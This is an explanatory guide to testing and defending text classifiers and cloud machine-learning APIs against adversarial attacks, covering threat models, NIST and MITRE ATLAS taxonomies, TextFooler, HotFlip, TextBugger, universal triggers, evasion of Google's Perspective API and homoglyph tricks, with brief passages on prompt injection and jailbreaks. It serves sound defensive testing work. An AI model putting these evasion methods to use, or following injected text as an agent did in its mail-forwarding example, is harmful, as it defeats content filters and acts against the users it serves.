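# Attacks on language-processing models and cloud machine-learning APIs: how to test for them and defend against them

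## Language models, cloud APIs and what an attacker can reach

A language-processing model is a computer program that has learned from large amounts of text how to label, score, translate or write text. Many businesses rent these models from a provider instead of running the models themselves. They use them over the internet through an application programming interface, or API. The customer's program sends text in an agreed format, and the provider's computers return a result. *Securing Machine Learning in the Cloud* (2020), a review of research on these services, describes two kinds, both sold as "machine learning as a service". The provider can train a model on data that the customer uploads, or run a finished model on whatever inputs the customer sends.

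A text classifier sorts its input into one of a few fixed classes, such as spam or not spam, toxic or harmless, or positive or negative in sentiment. An attacker who fools it gets a wrong label. A large language model (LLM) writes text piece by piece, and its developers have trained it to follow instructions, so the same model can summarise a contract, answer a customer or write code. An attacker who fools an LLM may get text that the developers trained it to withhold or, if the LLM operates other software, trigger an action that nobody authorised.

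Adversarial machine learning is the study of such attacks and of defences against them. The field's main taxonomy is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It warns that although cryptographers can often prove a cipher secure under stated conditions, nobody has comparable proofs for the learning algorithms in wide use, and people adopt most defences because they seem to work in practice. Certified robustness, a mathematical guarantee that no change within a stated set alters the model's answer, is a partial exception, but it covers only that set of changes, and everything else can only be tested.

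### One sentence on its way through an API

A website that collects film reviews might pay a provider to identify the favourable ones. When a visitor types "The movie was absolutely fantastic and I loved it!", the site's program sends the provider a request, called a query, containing the sentence and the site's API key (a secret string the provider uses to identify and bill the customer).

An attacker already has two openings. An attacker who visits the site controls every character of the sentence they write. Anyone who obtains the key can also send their own queries at the site's expense.

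The provider's gateway checks the key and counts the query against the customer's limits. A tokeniser then splits the sentence into tokens, which are words, word fragments or single characters from a fixed vocabulary, each with its own number. A common word like "movie" usually stays whole, while a misspelling like "f4ntastic" tends to break into fragments. The model receives only the list of numbers. Two strings that look the same to a human moderator can produce different lists, which an attacker can exploit.

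The model replaces each number with an embedding, a long list of values that represents the token, and passes these lists through many layers of arithmetic. Training sets the constants in that arithmetic, which are called parameters. Outsiders can seldom access the parameters of a hosted model. The training data is easier to reach because developers collect much of it from the public internet, where an attacker can place harmful examples. This is called data poisoning.

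Out of the last layer come the logits, the model's raw scores. A sentiment classifier has one for each class. Suppose the film review gets 3 for "positive" and −1 for "negative". A standard formula, the softmax, turns the logits *z* into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

With these made-up logits, "positive" comes out at about 0.98. This is the confidence score, the probability a model reports for its answer, and it may not match how often such answers are correct. An LLM goes through the same steps with one logit for every token in its vocabulary. It picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and runs again, until it produces a marker that ends the answer. Many LLMs first write a reasoning trace, the text a model produces while working towards an answer. Providers often hide this trace from customers.

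How much an attacker learns from each query depends on what the API returns. If a sentiment API returns only a label, an attacker who alters a review learns only whether the label changed. If it also returns a confidence score, the attacker can learn from failed attempts too. A drop from 0.98 to 0.71 leaves the label at "positive" but shows that the change was worth keeping. Customers can also store the API's answers and train a model on them.

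An application built on an LLM usually sends the model the operator's standing instructions and the user's question, and often passages that the program has fetched from a web page, an email or a database. The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens. An attacker who can edit the web page can therefore get text to the model without an account or an API key. If the model follows that text as though the user or operator had written it, the attacker has carried out a prompt injection.

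### Why changing words differs from changing pixels

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a model errs, although a person would still read it correctly. Much of the theory comes from work on images, where the attacker has an easier job. An image is a grid of brightness values, and each value can go up or down a little. An attacker who knows the parameters can calculate the gradient, meaning how much the model's error would grow if each pixel became slightly lighter or darker, and then nudge all the pixels at once. Written out, the attacker looks for the change δ that

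maximises *l*(*f*(*x* + δ), *y*), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel *i*.

Here *x* is the image, *y* its correct class, *f* the model and *l* the loss, a number that rises as the answer gets worse. If the limit ε is two or three steps on a 256-level brightness scale, a person sees the same picture as before, so the correct answer is almost certainly still *y* and nobody has to check.

Text is made of discrete tokens, so an attacker can't change a word by an arbitrarily small amount. An attacker can calculate a gradient for the embeddings and take a small step along it, but the result will almost always be a point that matches no token, and the API accepts only text. Moving to the nearest real token is also risky, because a small change in the embedding can reverse the meaning of the sentence. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021)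 notes that a word's neighbours in common embeddings can include its opposite: "fast" lies near "slow", and "east" near "west".

So when text is altered, someone has to check whether the original label is still correct. The film review above is an example from Roth and colleagues, who alter it at several levels. They change a character ("f4ntastic"), a word ("film" for "movie") and a phrase ("cinematic experience"). A person reads all three versions as praise, so a classifier that labels any of them negative has made a mistake. Their example at the level of word fragments turns "fantastic" into "fantastical", and a fussy reader might object that this changes the meaning. If "dreadful" replaced "fantastic", the label "negative" would be correct.

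A translation example from the same survey is harder to judge. Attackers changed "100F" to "102F" in a short English cry for help about the heat, and the German translation gave the temperature as 22C. The model plainly failed, since 102F is not 22C, but the change also slightly altered the sentence's meaning. Roth and colleagues accept the example under a rule that the text must not look suspicious to a person, and reject it under a rule that the meaning must stay the same. Readers of a claim that an attack fools a classifier nine times in ten should therefore check which rule the testers used and who checked that it was met, because some of the successes may be sentences whose correct label had changed.

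Because the attacker cannot adjust the text gradually towards a good alteration, they have to search for one. The review has nine words. With 50 candidate replacements for each, there are 450 ways to change one word, 90,000 ways to change two and about 10.5 million ways to change three. An attacker who can see a model's outputs but not its parameters must send one query for every candidate tested. Practical attacks mainly work by reducing the number of candidates tested from millions to a few hundred. Knowing how many queries an attack needs can help a provider work out how to stop it.

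### A threat model in four lines

A threat model describes the attacker a defence is supposed to stop. A useful one can be just four lines, stating the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and budget.

Vassilev and colleagues classify attackers' goals by the property of the system they want to break. An attack on availability makes the service slow or useless for others, for instance by sending inputs that take an unusual amount of computing to process. An attack on integrity makes the model give wrong answers. Their privacy category includes leaks of training data and theft of the model itself, which other branches of computer security would class under confidentiality.

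An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box access, where they know the model's parameters, to black-box access, where they can only send inputs and see outputs. NIST calls everything in between gray-box. White-box attacks are useful for testing even a hosted service whose parameters sit on the provider's machines because, according to Vassilev and colleagues, they show how the system fares against the worst possible adversary. A more practical reason to run them is that an attacker can download a public model, build an attack using its parameters, and send the result to the hosted model. If the attack also works there, it is said to transfer.

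The knowledge line should also record whether the attacker knows about the defence. An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence. For example, a spelling corrector in front of a spam filter may work very well against ordinary misspellings but badly against someone who has worked out which misspellings it corrects into harmless words. Tests without adaptive attacks mostly measure how a defence performs against attackers who don't know about it.

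Access means the points along the sentence's path that the attacker can reach. Budget covers queries, money, time and accounts. Here are the four lines for a spammer, a rival developer and a thief of API keys.

| | Spammer | Rival developer | Thief of API keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Get a message past a filter with its sales pitch still readable | Build a competing model from the provider's answers | Use or resell the service at the key owner's expense |
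| Knowledge | Little about this filter, perhaps everything about a similar public model | Documentation and general expertise, but no parameters | None needed |
| Access | Sends messages and learns at most whether each one arrived | Paid accounts, with full answers and any scores the API returns | Whatever the key permits |
| Budget | Many cheap attempts, until the platform closes the accounts | As many queries as cost less than doing the development alone | The owner's spending limit, until somebody revokes the key |

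A defence that works against one attacker can be worthless against another. Training the classifier better hurts the spammer, who depends on its mistakes, but not the rival developer, who wants correct answers. Model extraction means recovering a model's parameters or copying its behaviour through queries. Each query may be an ordinary question, so a provider who inspects queries one at a time could miss the whole attack. A spending cap will do more than robustness research against someone who steals an API key, because the thief does not care how the model works.

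Whitehouse (2026), in *CTO at NCSC Summary*, quotes a November 2026 warning from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre about attackers who combine automated hacking tools with cheap open models or "illegal API resellers". It is unclear from the quoted passage how the resellers get the access they sell, but stolen keys and accounts opened under false names are obvious possibilities.

Tests against any of these attackers often measure the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of targeted inputs, on which an attack achieves its stated goal. The choice between attempts and inputs can change the figure a lot. Suppose a spammer has 100 messages and sends ten variants of each. If 90 of the 1,000 variants get through, covering 60 of the messages, the success rate is 9 per cent by attempts and 60 per cent by messages. The 60 per cent figure is the relevant one if the spammer needs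 only one variant of each message to arrive.

The false positive rate is the share of legitimate inputs that a defence wrongly blocks. It has to be very low, because legitimate inputs usually far outnumber attacks. If a service receives a million legitimate messages and 1,000 attacks a day, a filter that stops 90 per cent of the attacks and has a false positive rate of 1 per cent will block 900 attacks and 10,000 legitimate messages. Only about one in twelve blocked messages is an attack.

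### From classifiers to agents

Attacks on systems that learn from text are older than chatbots. Vassilev and colleagues date the first poisoning attack on spam classification to 2008. *Securing Machine Learning in the Cloud* reviews 31 studies of attacks and defences for cloud-hosted models, found in a literature search in June 2020. Nineteen cover attacks, six cover defences and six cover both. The targets included services from Google, Amazon and IBM, and many of the targets processed images. One attack needed only black-box access to fool two models at the company Clarifai, which recognised brand names and celebrities.

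A classifier fails when its label is wrong, but an LLM that follows instructions can also fail by doing what its user asks, if its developer trained it to refuse. An input that gets past this training is called a jailbreak. The 2025 NIST taxonomy classes these failures as "misuse violations", a category that appears only in its half on generative AI (systems that produce content) and not in its half on predictive AI, which includes classifiers.

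Developers then connected LLMs to other software. An agent is an LLM-based program that takes actions, such as browsing the web or running commands on a computer, with limited human supervision. A prompt injection can make a chatbot that only writes answers produce bad text, but it may make an agent with access to a mailbox forward the mail. The security company Zenity worked with the non-profit research organisation MITRE on the first 14 agent-focused techniques and sub-techniques in ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks, which added them in its September 2025 update.

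Classifiers are still in use. Vassilev and colleagues observed in 2025 that predictive systems still accounted for most industrial uses of AI. Providers also use classifiers to screen the inputs and outputs of their LLMs, so the older technique of altering spelling to fool a classifier can still be one step in an attack on a new model.

### The NIST taxonomy and MITRE ATLAS

Testers, providers and auditors need the same names for the same attacks, and the vocabularies they are most likely to share are NIST's and MITRE's. The current final edition of NIST's taxonomy, AI 100-2 E2025 (March 2025), sorts attacks by type of system, stage in the system's life cycle, and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. It gives each kind of attack an identifier that testers can cite in their reports, such as NISTAML.025 for black-box evasion, which is the spammer's method, and NISTAML.018 for prompt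 injection.

The other two attackers fit the AI 100-2 taxonomy less well. Model extraction has an identifier, NISTAML.031, but the index lists it only under predictive AI, although LLMs are the models a rival developer would most like to copy today. Key theft has no entry, because Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the platforms that host models to traditional cybersecurity. A provider that relied on AI 100-2 alone could therefore address every attack it lists and still have customers' keys exposed in public code.

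In November 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft successor under the same title, numbered SP 2400-102 E2026, and is taking comments until 18 December. The draft concentrates on attacks against agents and indexes them separately. It also uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the 2025 edition uses "AI". Until NIST finishes the draft, the 2025 identifiers are the ones to cite.

ATLAS, short for Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems, starts from what attackers do. MITRE modelled it on ATT&CK, its widely used catalogue of how computer intruders behave. The reference page *MITRE ATLAS* describes a tactic as the "why" of an attacker's action and a technique as the "how". One of the tactics is credential access, which covers the key thief. ATLAS also covers the rival developer, in an entry copied by MISP, an open-source project for sharing information about threats. In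 that entry, the attacker queries a model repeatedly, collects its answers as labels and trains a separate model to imitate it. The entry adds that an attacker can use the copy to craft adversarial inputs, which amounts to having white-box access to a stand-in for the real target.

ATLAS also records evidence, which helps in deciding what to test first. It includes case studies, and since version 5.0.0 it has graded the maturity of each technique, according to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025). "Feasible", for example, means the technique has worked in a research or academic setting, which is much less cause for alarm than use by a criminal.

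The ATLAS catalogue grew from 30 techniques and 13 case studies at its opening in June 2021 (MITRE ATLAS, 2021) to 84 techniques and 42 case studies in version 5.1.0 of November 2025, according to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*. The same source mentions a version 5.4.0 from February 2026, but that is unlikely to be the latest. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reported in May that MITRE had moved to monthly releases. A test report that cites ATLAS should give the version used, so that later readers can tell whether the testers skipped a technique or MITRE had not yet added it.

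## Testing a text classifier with changed words and spellings

To test a text classifier against altered text, a tester searches for the smallest change that flips the classifier's label while preserving the text's meaning for a human reader. Roth and colleagues divide every attack of this kind into a goal, a set of allowed changes, a set of constraints and a search method. Two tests that differ in only one of these parts can give very different success rates for the same classifier, so a tester should report all four.

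The attacker's goal determines which errors count. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it gives a particular wrong label. The two are equivalent when there are only two classes, but the owner of a spam filter will still want separate figures for spam labelled as legitimate and legitimate mail labelled as spam.

The allowed changes range from swapping any character for any other to replacing words with synonyms. In between are typing errors and look-alike characters, which the next section covers. Unrestricted character swaps fool a classifier most easily but tend to garble the text. Synonyms preserve the text better, but a thesaurus lists synonyms for every sense of a word, and a program can pick one for the wrong sense. Programs that choose replacements from nearby words in an embedding often use a "counter-fitted"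 embedding, adjusted so that synonyms lie close together and opposites far apart.

An altered text is a fair test only if it meets certain constraints. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, sort these into four groups: meaning, grammar, the number of characters changed, and whether a reader would suspect that the text had been altered. Their example is Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Writing "winter's day" changes the meaning, "compares thee" breaks the grammar, and "Am I gonna compare thee" would look odd to anyone who knows the period. The right constraints depend on the attacker. Someone who alters a pirated book to get it past a filter may not need to hide the changes, because the people who download it may know about them and not mind.

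The search method sets the order in which the tester tries changes. Most programs estimate how much each word influences the label and start with the most influential. Some use beam search, which keeps several partly altered texts at once, and others use a genetic algorithm to produce new texts from a population of altered ones.

### A worked example

Imagine a simple sentiment classifier that gives each word a weight, adds the weights into a score *s*, and converts the score into a probability of "positive" with the two-class form of the softmax:

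*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*s*))

The classifier's input is "A superb performance saved a dull script". The weights are +2.0 for "superb", +0.4 for "saved", −1.5 for "dull" and zero for the other words. They add up to a score of 0.9, which gives a 71 per cent probability that the text is positive, so the label is "positive".

The tester cannot see the weights, but can delete one word at a time and send what remains.

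| Word deleted | Score | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 71% |
| superb | −1.1 | 25% |
| saved | 0.5 | 62% |
| dull | 2.4 | 92% |

"Superb" matters most, so the tester tries synonyms for it. Suppose "splendid" has a weight of only +0.9, perhaps because few favourable reviews in the training data used it. The score becomes 0.9 + 0.4 − 1.5 = −0.2, and the probability drops to 45 per cent. The label changes to "negative", although a person would still read the sentence as praise for the performance.

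The tester changed one of the text's seven words. Ranking the words took eight queries, one for the original text and one for each version with a word deleted. Testing each synonym took one more query. Trying 50 replacements for every word would have taken 350 queries.

If the classifier returned only labels, the ranking would be much poorer, because deleting either "saved" or "dull" leaves the label at "positive". In a long review, deleting any single word would probably leave the label unchanged, so the tester would have no ranking.

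### TextFooler, step by step

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, a program that works this way with several added filters. It needs the target's confidence scores but not its parameters. *destroR* (2025), a study of attacks on Bangla-language models, still treats TextFooler as a standard baseline.

TextFooler first deletes each word in turn and records how far the confidence in the correct label falls. If a deletion flips the label, TextFooler adds the rise in the other label's confidence to that fall. In the example above, "superb" would score 0.46 + 0.46 = 0.92 and "saved" 0.09. TextFooler then excludes very common words such as "the" and "when", because replacing them tends to break the grammar.

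Starting with the top-ranked word, it collects up to 50 replacements from a counter-fitted embedding, each with a cosine similarity to the original word of more than 0.7. Cosine similarity measures how nearly two embeddings point in the same direction, and its maximum is 1. It discards any candidate that is a different part of speech. It then puts each remaining candidate into the text, compares the new version with the old using a separate model, the Universal Sentence Encoder, and discards the candidate if the two versions are too dissimilar.

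TextFooler queries the classifier only with the candidates that remain after filtering. If any of them flip the label, it keeps the one of those that leaves the text most similar to the original and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the candidate that most lowers the classifier's confidence in the original label and moves on to the next word.

Jin and colleagues tested TextFooler on 1,000 texts from each of several datasets. Their strongest target was BERT, a 2018 language model that developers train further for a particular classification task. On IMDB film reviews, which average 215 words, BERT's accuracy fell from 90.9 to 13.6 per cent. The attack success rate, which is the fall divided by the original accuracy, was 85 per cent. TextFooler changed 6.1 per cent of the words and sent 1,134 queries per review. On film reviews of about 20 words, it changed 16.7 per cent of the words and sent 166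 queries per review, and accuracy fell from 86.0 to 11.5 per cent.

Much of the attack's effect came from the ranking. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words but chose them at random, BERT's accuracy on the short reviews was still 68.3 per cent.

The success rate also depended on the direction of the attack. On a dataset of real and fake news articles, TextFooler succeeded against BERT about 80 per cent of the time, but making a real article look fake was easy and the reverse was much harder. The average would therefore mislead a platform worried about fake stories passing as real.

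### Gradients, misspellings and a language model's suggestions

TextFooler sends so many queries because it has to test candidates individually. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, assumed white-box access and avoided most of that work. HotFlip represents each character as a list of zeros with a single 1 that marks which character it is, and calculates the gradient of the loss *J* with respect to that list. The estimated effect of replacing character *a* with character *b* at a given position is

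Δ*J* ≈ ∂*J*/∂*x*_b − ∂*J*/∂*x*_a

One forward and one backward pass through the model give this estimate for every possible swap in the text. For a 200-character news item and a 70-character alphabet, someone without access to the gradients would need 13,800 queries to check the same swaps. HotFlip combines the best swaps using a beam search that keeps ten candidates at a time.

HotFlip made a classifier that processed text character by character and sorted news into four topics misclassify 98.2 per cent of texts. In a separate run, which counted a success only if the wrong label had a confidence of at least 0.5, it changed 4.2 per cent of the characters on average. People's median accuracy was only slightly lower on altered texts (85.7 per cent) than on clean ones (87.5 per cent). Changing one letter could move the model's representation of a word close to that of a quite different word,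 as when "local" became "loral" and ended up near "moral" and "coral".

HotFlip did far worse when it replaced whole words. Ebrahimi and colleagues required each replacement to be similar in meaning and the same part of speech, and they did not replace very common words. Under those rules, one or two replacements changed the classifier's label for only 41 film reviews, 2 per cent of those it had labelled correctly.

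*TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) mixes misspellings with synonyms. With only API access, it first sends each sentence separately to find those that contribute most to the label, then ranks the words in those sentences by the effect of deleting each one. For each important word it tries five changes: adding a space, dropping a letter, swapping two neighbouring letters, substituting a letter that looks similar or sits nearby on the keyboard, and substituting a similar word. It keeps the change that lowers the classifier's confidence most.

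Misspellings worked well partly because many classifiers of the time had a fixed dictionary of whole words and treated everything outside it as the same "unknown" word. In a film review, "terrible" is strong evidence of a negative opinion, but with a letter missing it becomes an unknown word that counts for little. Classifiers that split text into word fragments keep more of the misspelled word, although the fragments may rarely have appeared together in the training data.

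The choice of word matters as much as the misspelling. When Li, Ji and colleagues altered 10 per cent of the words at random, they fooled their own models less than 3 per cent of the time. TextBugger, with white-box access to the same models, succeeded 80 to 95 per cent of the time. A classifier can therefore handle ordinary typos well and still fail against an attacker. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) uses a fixed list of surface changes instead of an automated search. Such a test is easy to run and repeat, but it mostly measures how the classifier handles untidy text.

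*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses a copy of BERT to suggest replacement words. BERT learned language by guessing hidden words, so unlike a thesaurus, it can suggest words that fit the surrounding sentence. The attack leaves the original word visible to BERT, because if it hid "cat" in "I like the cat", "dog" would fit just as well. Antonyms often fit too, so the attack filters them out for sentiment tasks.

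On the IMDB reviews, BERT-Attack cut the accuracy of a BERT classifier from 90.9 to 11.4 per cent. It changed 4.4 per cent of the words and needed 454 queries per review, well under half as many as TextFooler. Human readers labelled 91 per cent of the original reviews correctly and 85 per cent of the altered ones. Their accuracy fell further, from 90 to 70 per cent, on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The replacements had probably changed the correct answer in a fair number of those cases.

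### Adding words and sentences

An attacker can also leave the original text alone and add something to it. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for one short string, called a trigger, that would produce a chosen wrong label on any text. If *t* is a text, *ỹ* the wrong label and *l* the loss, the search looks for the trigger *a* that

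minimises the average of *l*(*f*(*a* + *t*), *ỹ*) over all texts *t* in the dataset,

where *a* + *t* means the trigger followed by the text. The search starts with a dummy trigger such as "the the the" and uses gradients, much as HotFlip does, to replace its words until the loss stops falling. Wallace and colleagues barred words that express sentiment, since putting "amazing" in front of a bad review would prove little.

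Adding three unrelated words to the start of favourable film reviews cut a classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2 to 29.1 per cent. One word cut it to 46 per cent, and ten words cut it to 13 per cent. Building such a trigger requires white-box access to some model, but anyone can then paste it into a message without querying the target.

Triggers found using one model can also work on another. In natural language inference, adding "nobody" to the start of the second sentence reduced accuracy on true entailments from 90.9 to 0.5 per cent on a model that was not used in the search. The models had learned to treat certain words as signs of a contradiction, regardless of the rest of the sentence. Because "nobody" can change what a sentence means, this result is better evidence of a shortcut in the training data than of a clean adversarial example.

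Triggers made of unrelated words are easy to spot, and *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) notes that simple rules can detect them. Such rules may not help for long, because *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) had already produced effective triggers that looked natural to people.

The five methods described so far compare as follows. For TextFooler, BERT-Attack and the triggers, the success rate is the fall in accuracy divided by the original accuracy.

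| Method | Access needed | Target | Success rate | Amount changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | White-box | Character-based news classifier | 98% | 4.2% of characters | None to a hosted model |
| TextFooler | Confidence scores | BERT, IMDB reviews | 85% | 6.1% of words | 1,134 |
| BERT-Attack | Logits | BERT, IMDB reviews | 87% | 4.4% of words | 454 |
| TextBugger | Confidence scores | Four cloud sentiment services, IMDB reviews | 70–100% | 1.2–8.6% of words | Not reported |
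| Universal triggers | White-box to build, none to use | Sentiment classifier, favourable reviews | 66% | Three words added | None |

In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) added whole sentences to the paragraphs that a system had to answer questions about. Their program changed the details of a question and attached a made-up answer. It turned "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" into "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Paid workers then corrected the grammar and threw out any sentence that contradicted the true answer.

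Across sixteen systems, the average F1 score, which measures how much the given answer overlaps with the correct one, fell from 75.4 to 36.4 per cent. People scored 92.6 per cent on the original paragraphs and 89.2 per cent on paragraphs with one such sentence chosen at random.

A classifier that a synonym can fool is oversensitive, because its answer changes when the meaning does not. The systems Jia and Liang tested had the opposite problem. They were "overstable", accepting a sentence about NBC and foreign distribution as the answer to a question about ABC and domestic distribution. A tester can check a classifier for overstability by making changes that should flip the label, such as adding "not", and counting how often the label stays the same.

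### Tests on commercial services

*Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues, 2017) describes an attack on Perspective, a Google service that estimates how likely a reader is to find a comment toxic. On 24 February 2017, the researchers took nine abusive sample phrases from the service's new demonstration page and altered the insulting words by repeating or swapping letters, or by inserting full stops or spaces. Scores fell from between 79 and 91 per cent to between 2 and 20 per cent. A change that worked on a word in one phrase was likely to work in other phrases too, so an abusive user could build up a list of such changes and reuse it.

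They then negated the same phrases, mostly by adding "not", and the scores stayed between 65 and 84 per cent. Perspective rated a denial that someone was stupid nearly as toxic as the insult. The study shows that these weaknesses existed, but it covers only nine phrases and doesn't count failed attempts, so it gives no success rate.

The following year, Li, Ji and colleagues ran TextBugger against commercial services and reported its success rates. The first four rows are for sentiment analysis of IMDB reviews, and the last is for toxicity detection on Wikipedia comments.

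| Service | Accuracy before | Success rate | Words changed | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud NLP | 85.3% | 70.1% | 1.9% | 33 |
| IBM Watson | 89.6% | 97.1% | 8.6% | 99 |
| Microsoft Azure | 89.6% | 100% | 5.7% | 23 |
| Amazon Comprehend | 75.3% | 100% | 1.2% | 5 |
| Google Perspective | 98.7% | 60.1% | 5.6% | 103 |

Li, Ji and colleagues reported how long their attacks took rather than how many queries they used, so a provider can't use these figures to set a query limit. An attacker might not need many queries anyway, because altered reviews that the researchers built on their own models also worked on the sentiment services roughly 15 to 40 per cent of the time.

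The altered texts remained easy to understand. Paid readers gave 94.9 per cent of them the original label, compared with 95.5 per cent of unaltered texts. The readers noticed 30 per cent of the planted errors and 38 per cent of the existing ones.

The companies told Li, Ji and colleagues in 2018 that they would fix the problems in their next versions. Neither that promise nor the success rates in the table are evidence about these services in 2026, so customers who depend on them have to test them again.

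Perspective has a longer public record. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) reported that Perspective had improved greatly in three years in response to criticism, and that newspapers including The New York Times and El País had adopted it. Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023), in *Critical Perspectives*, tested it on a new benchmark after a further update in 2022 and still found "troubling shortcomings" in several categories of toxic language. *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025) used Perspective for its measurements and called it a leading tool, but warned about its limitations and possible biases. These papers do not settle whether misspelled insults still get past Perspective.

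### Do the altered texts still mean the same?

Many claimed successes of synonym attacks are doubtful. Morris and colleagues asked people to rate whether the changes made by two attacks preserved a text's meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and an older genetic attack averaged 2.70, both below the pass mark of 4 ("agree") that the researchers had proposed. A grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original for half of TextFooler's examples.

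One film review praised "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride". TextFooler changed this to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and BERT changed the review's label from positive to negative, as a person might well have done.

Morris and colleagues tightened TextFooler's limits until human raters agreed, on average, that the changed texts kept their meaning. They required a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 between each original word and its replacement, and at least 0.98 between the original and changed texts. They also added a grammar checker. The attack's success rates on five datasets fell from between 85 and 95 per cent to between 5 and 15 per cent, including a drop from 85.0 to 13.9 per cent on IMDB reviews.

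The limit on word similarity made the most difference. Removing it raised the success rate on short film reviews from 10.6 back to 52.9 per cent, whereas removing the grammar checker raised it only to 11.6 per cent. The search method made much less difference. Under the strict limits, a genetic algorithm succeeded on 12.0 per cent of the short reviews and TextFooler's simpler search on 10.6 per cent, although the genetic algorithm sent over 4,400 queries per text and TextFooler sent 27. When a new attack has a higher reported success rate than an old one, the first thing to check is whether its limits are looser.

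The strict figures probably undercount genuine errors, so the true share likely lies somewhere between the strict and the loose figures. In Jin and colleagues' study, human judges gave the original and altered versions of short film reviews the same label 92 per cent of the time. This is compatible with Morris and colleagues' finding, because a review can lose some of its meaning and still be favourable. For someone testing a sentiment classifier, a wrong label on such a review is a real error, even if the text would fail Morris and colleagues' test.

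Automatic similarity scores can't establish whether an altered text still has its original label. *Elephant in the Room* (2020) notes that its automatic measures did not check whether the sentiment had stayed the same, so it used paid workers to judge this. A tester can do the same by mixing altered and unaltered texts, asking people to label them without seeing the originals, and counting only the altered texts that people still label correctly.

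This objection applies less to misspelling attacks. Human accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in the HotFlip test and by less than one in the TextBugger test. The altered texts are full of errors and would fail a grammar constraint, but that wouldn't matter to someone posting abuse on a forum.

Even the strict figures are a problem for some services. If an attack works on one message in ten without changing its meaning, a spammer who sends a thousand messages can get about a hundred through.

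### A newer search, and language models as classifiers

Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026), in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, returned to genetic search with a program called GAversary. It starts with a population of copies of a text, each with up to five words changed. The copies that come closest to flipping the label are most likely to become parents, and each child inherits a random mix of its parents' replacements. The program then picks a word at random, uses up to four words on either side to find possible replacements, and keeps the one that shifts the classifier's score the most.

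On short film reviews, GAversary cut BERT's accuracy from 84.2 to 19.5 per cent. BAE, a 2020 attack that also takes its suggestions from BERT, cut it only to 36.5 per cent. GAversary used about 133 queries per text, twice as many as BAE but far fewer than the thousands that older genetic attacks needed. It was much weaker on news articles, where BERT's accuracy was still 73.2 per cent after the attack.

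Morris and colleagues' objection is fairly strong here. GAversary changed about 21 per cent of the words in the film reviews, against BAE's 14 per cent, and it has no rule on parts of speech or minimum similarity. In one review it replaced "dramatic" with "whopping". Singh and colleagues also found that all the attacks they compared tended to swap proper nouns, such as replacing Melbourne with another Australian city, which makes a news story false. They recommend GAversary when exposing as many weaknesses as possible matters more than staying faithful to the text.

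Their targets were BERT and two older designs. Many developers now classify text with an LLM that has no special training for the task. A prompt describes the classes, the model answers in words, and a program converts the answer into a label. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) attacks such classifiers and counts an altered sentence as adversarial only if it keeps the original meaning.

The four parts of the test still apply to an LLM classifier, but the search can be harder. If the API returns only text, the tester has no confidence score for ranking the input words, and may have to build the altered texts on another model and hope they transfer to the LLM. An attacker can also put a prompt injection in the text to be classified, which was not possible with BERT. A tester should try both altered texts and prompt injections, and should not assume that an LLM will fail as often as BERT did,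 or that its greater ability makes it safe.

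## Checking hidden characters and token boundaries

A careful reader can see the misspellings and synonyms described in the previous section, but an attacker can also change the text a model receives without changing what appears on the screen. The Unicode standard assigns each character a number, called a code point, and fonts turn code points into the shapes people read. Different strings of code points can produce the same shapes, so text that looks the same to a person can be different input to a model.

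Most fonts show the Latin "a" (code point 97) and the Cyrillic "а" (code point 1072) identically. If someone replaces the first "a" in "paypal" with the Cyrillic letter, a tokeniser that has "paypal" in its vocabulary no longer finds a match. It may split the word into fragments, such as "p", "а" and "ypal", or insert a marker for an unknown word. Either way, the model receives different numbers as input and can give a different answer. In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) entered both versions into Google Translate's English-to-Russian service. It translated the ordinary word as "PayPal" and the altered one as "папа", which means "dad".

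Classifiers fail in the same way. If a tester replaced the "e" in "superb" with a Cyrillic "е", the previous section's simple sentiment classifier would treat the word as unknown, and the label would flip to "negative", as if the tester had deleted the word.

### Four kinds of invisible change

Boucher and colleagues describe four ways to alter text like this, including invisible characters and homoglyphs. Invisible characters, such as the zero-width space, don't show on the screen but can split a word into unfamiliar tokens. Homoglyphs are look-alike letters, such as the one swapped into "paypal".

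Reordering controls exist because writers often mix English with Arabic and Hebrew, which run from right to left. Some controls override the normal direction, so characters appear in a different order from the one in which they are stored. In one example from *Bad Characters*, the screen shows a request to send money to account 1234, but the digits are stored as 4321, so the French translation names account 4321.

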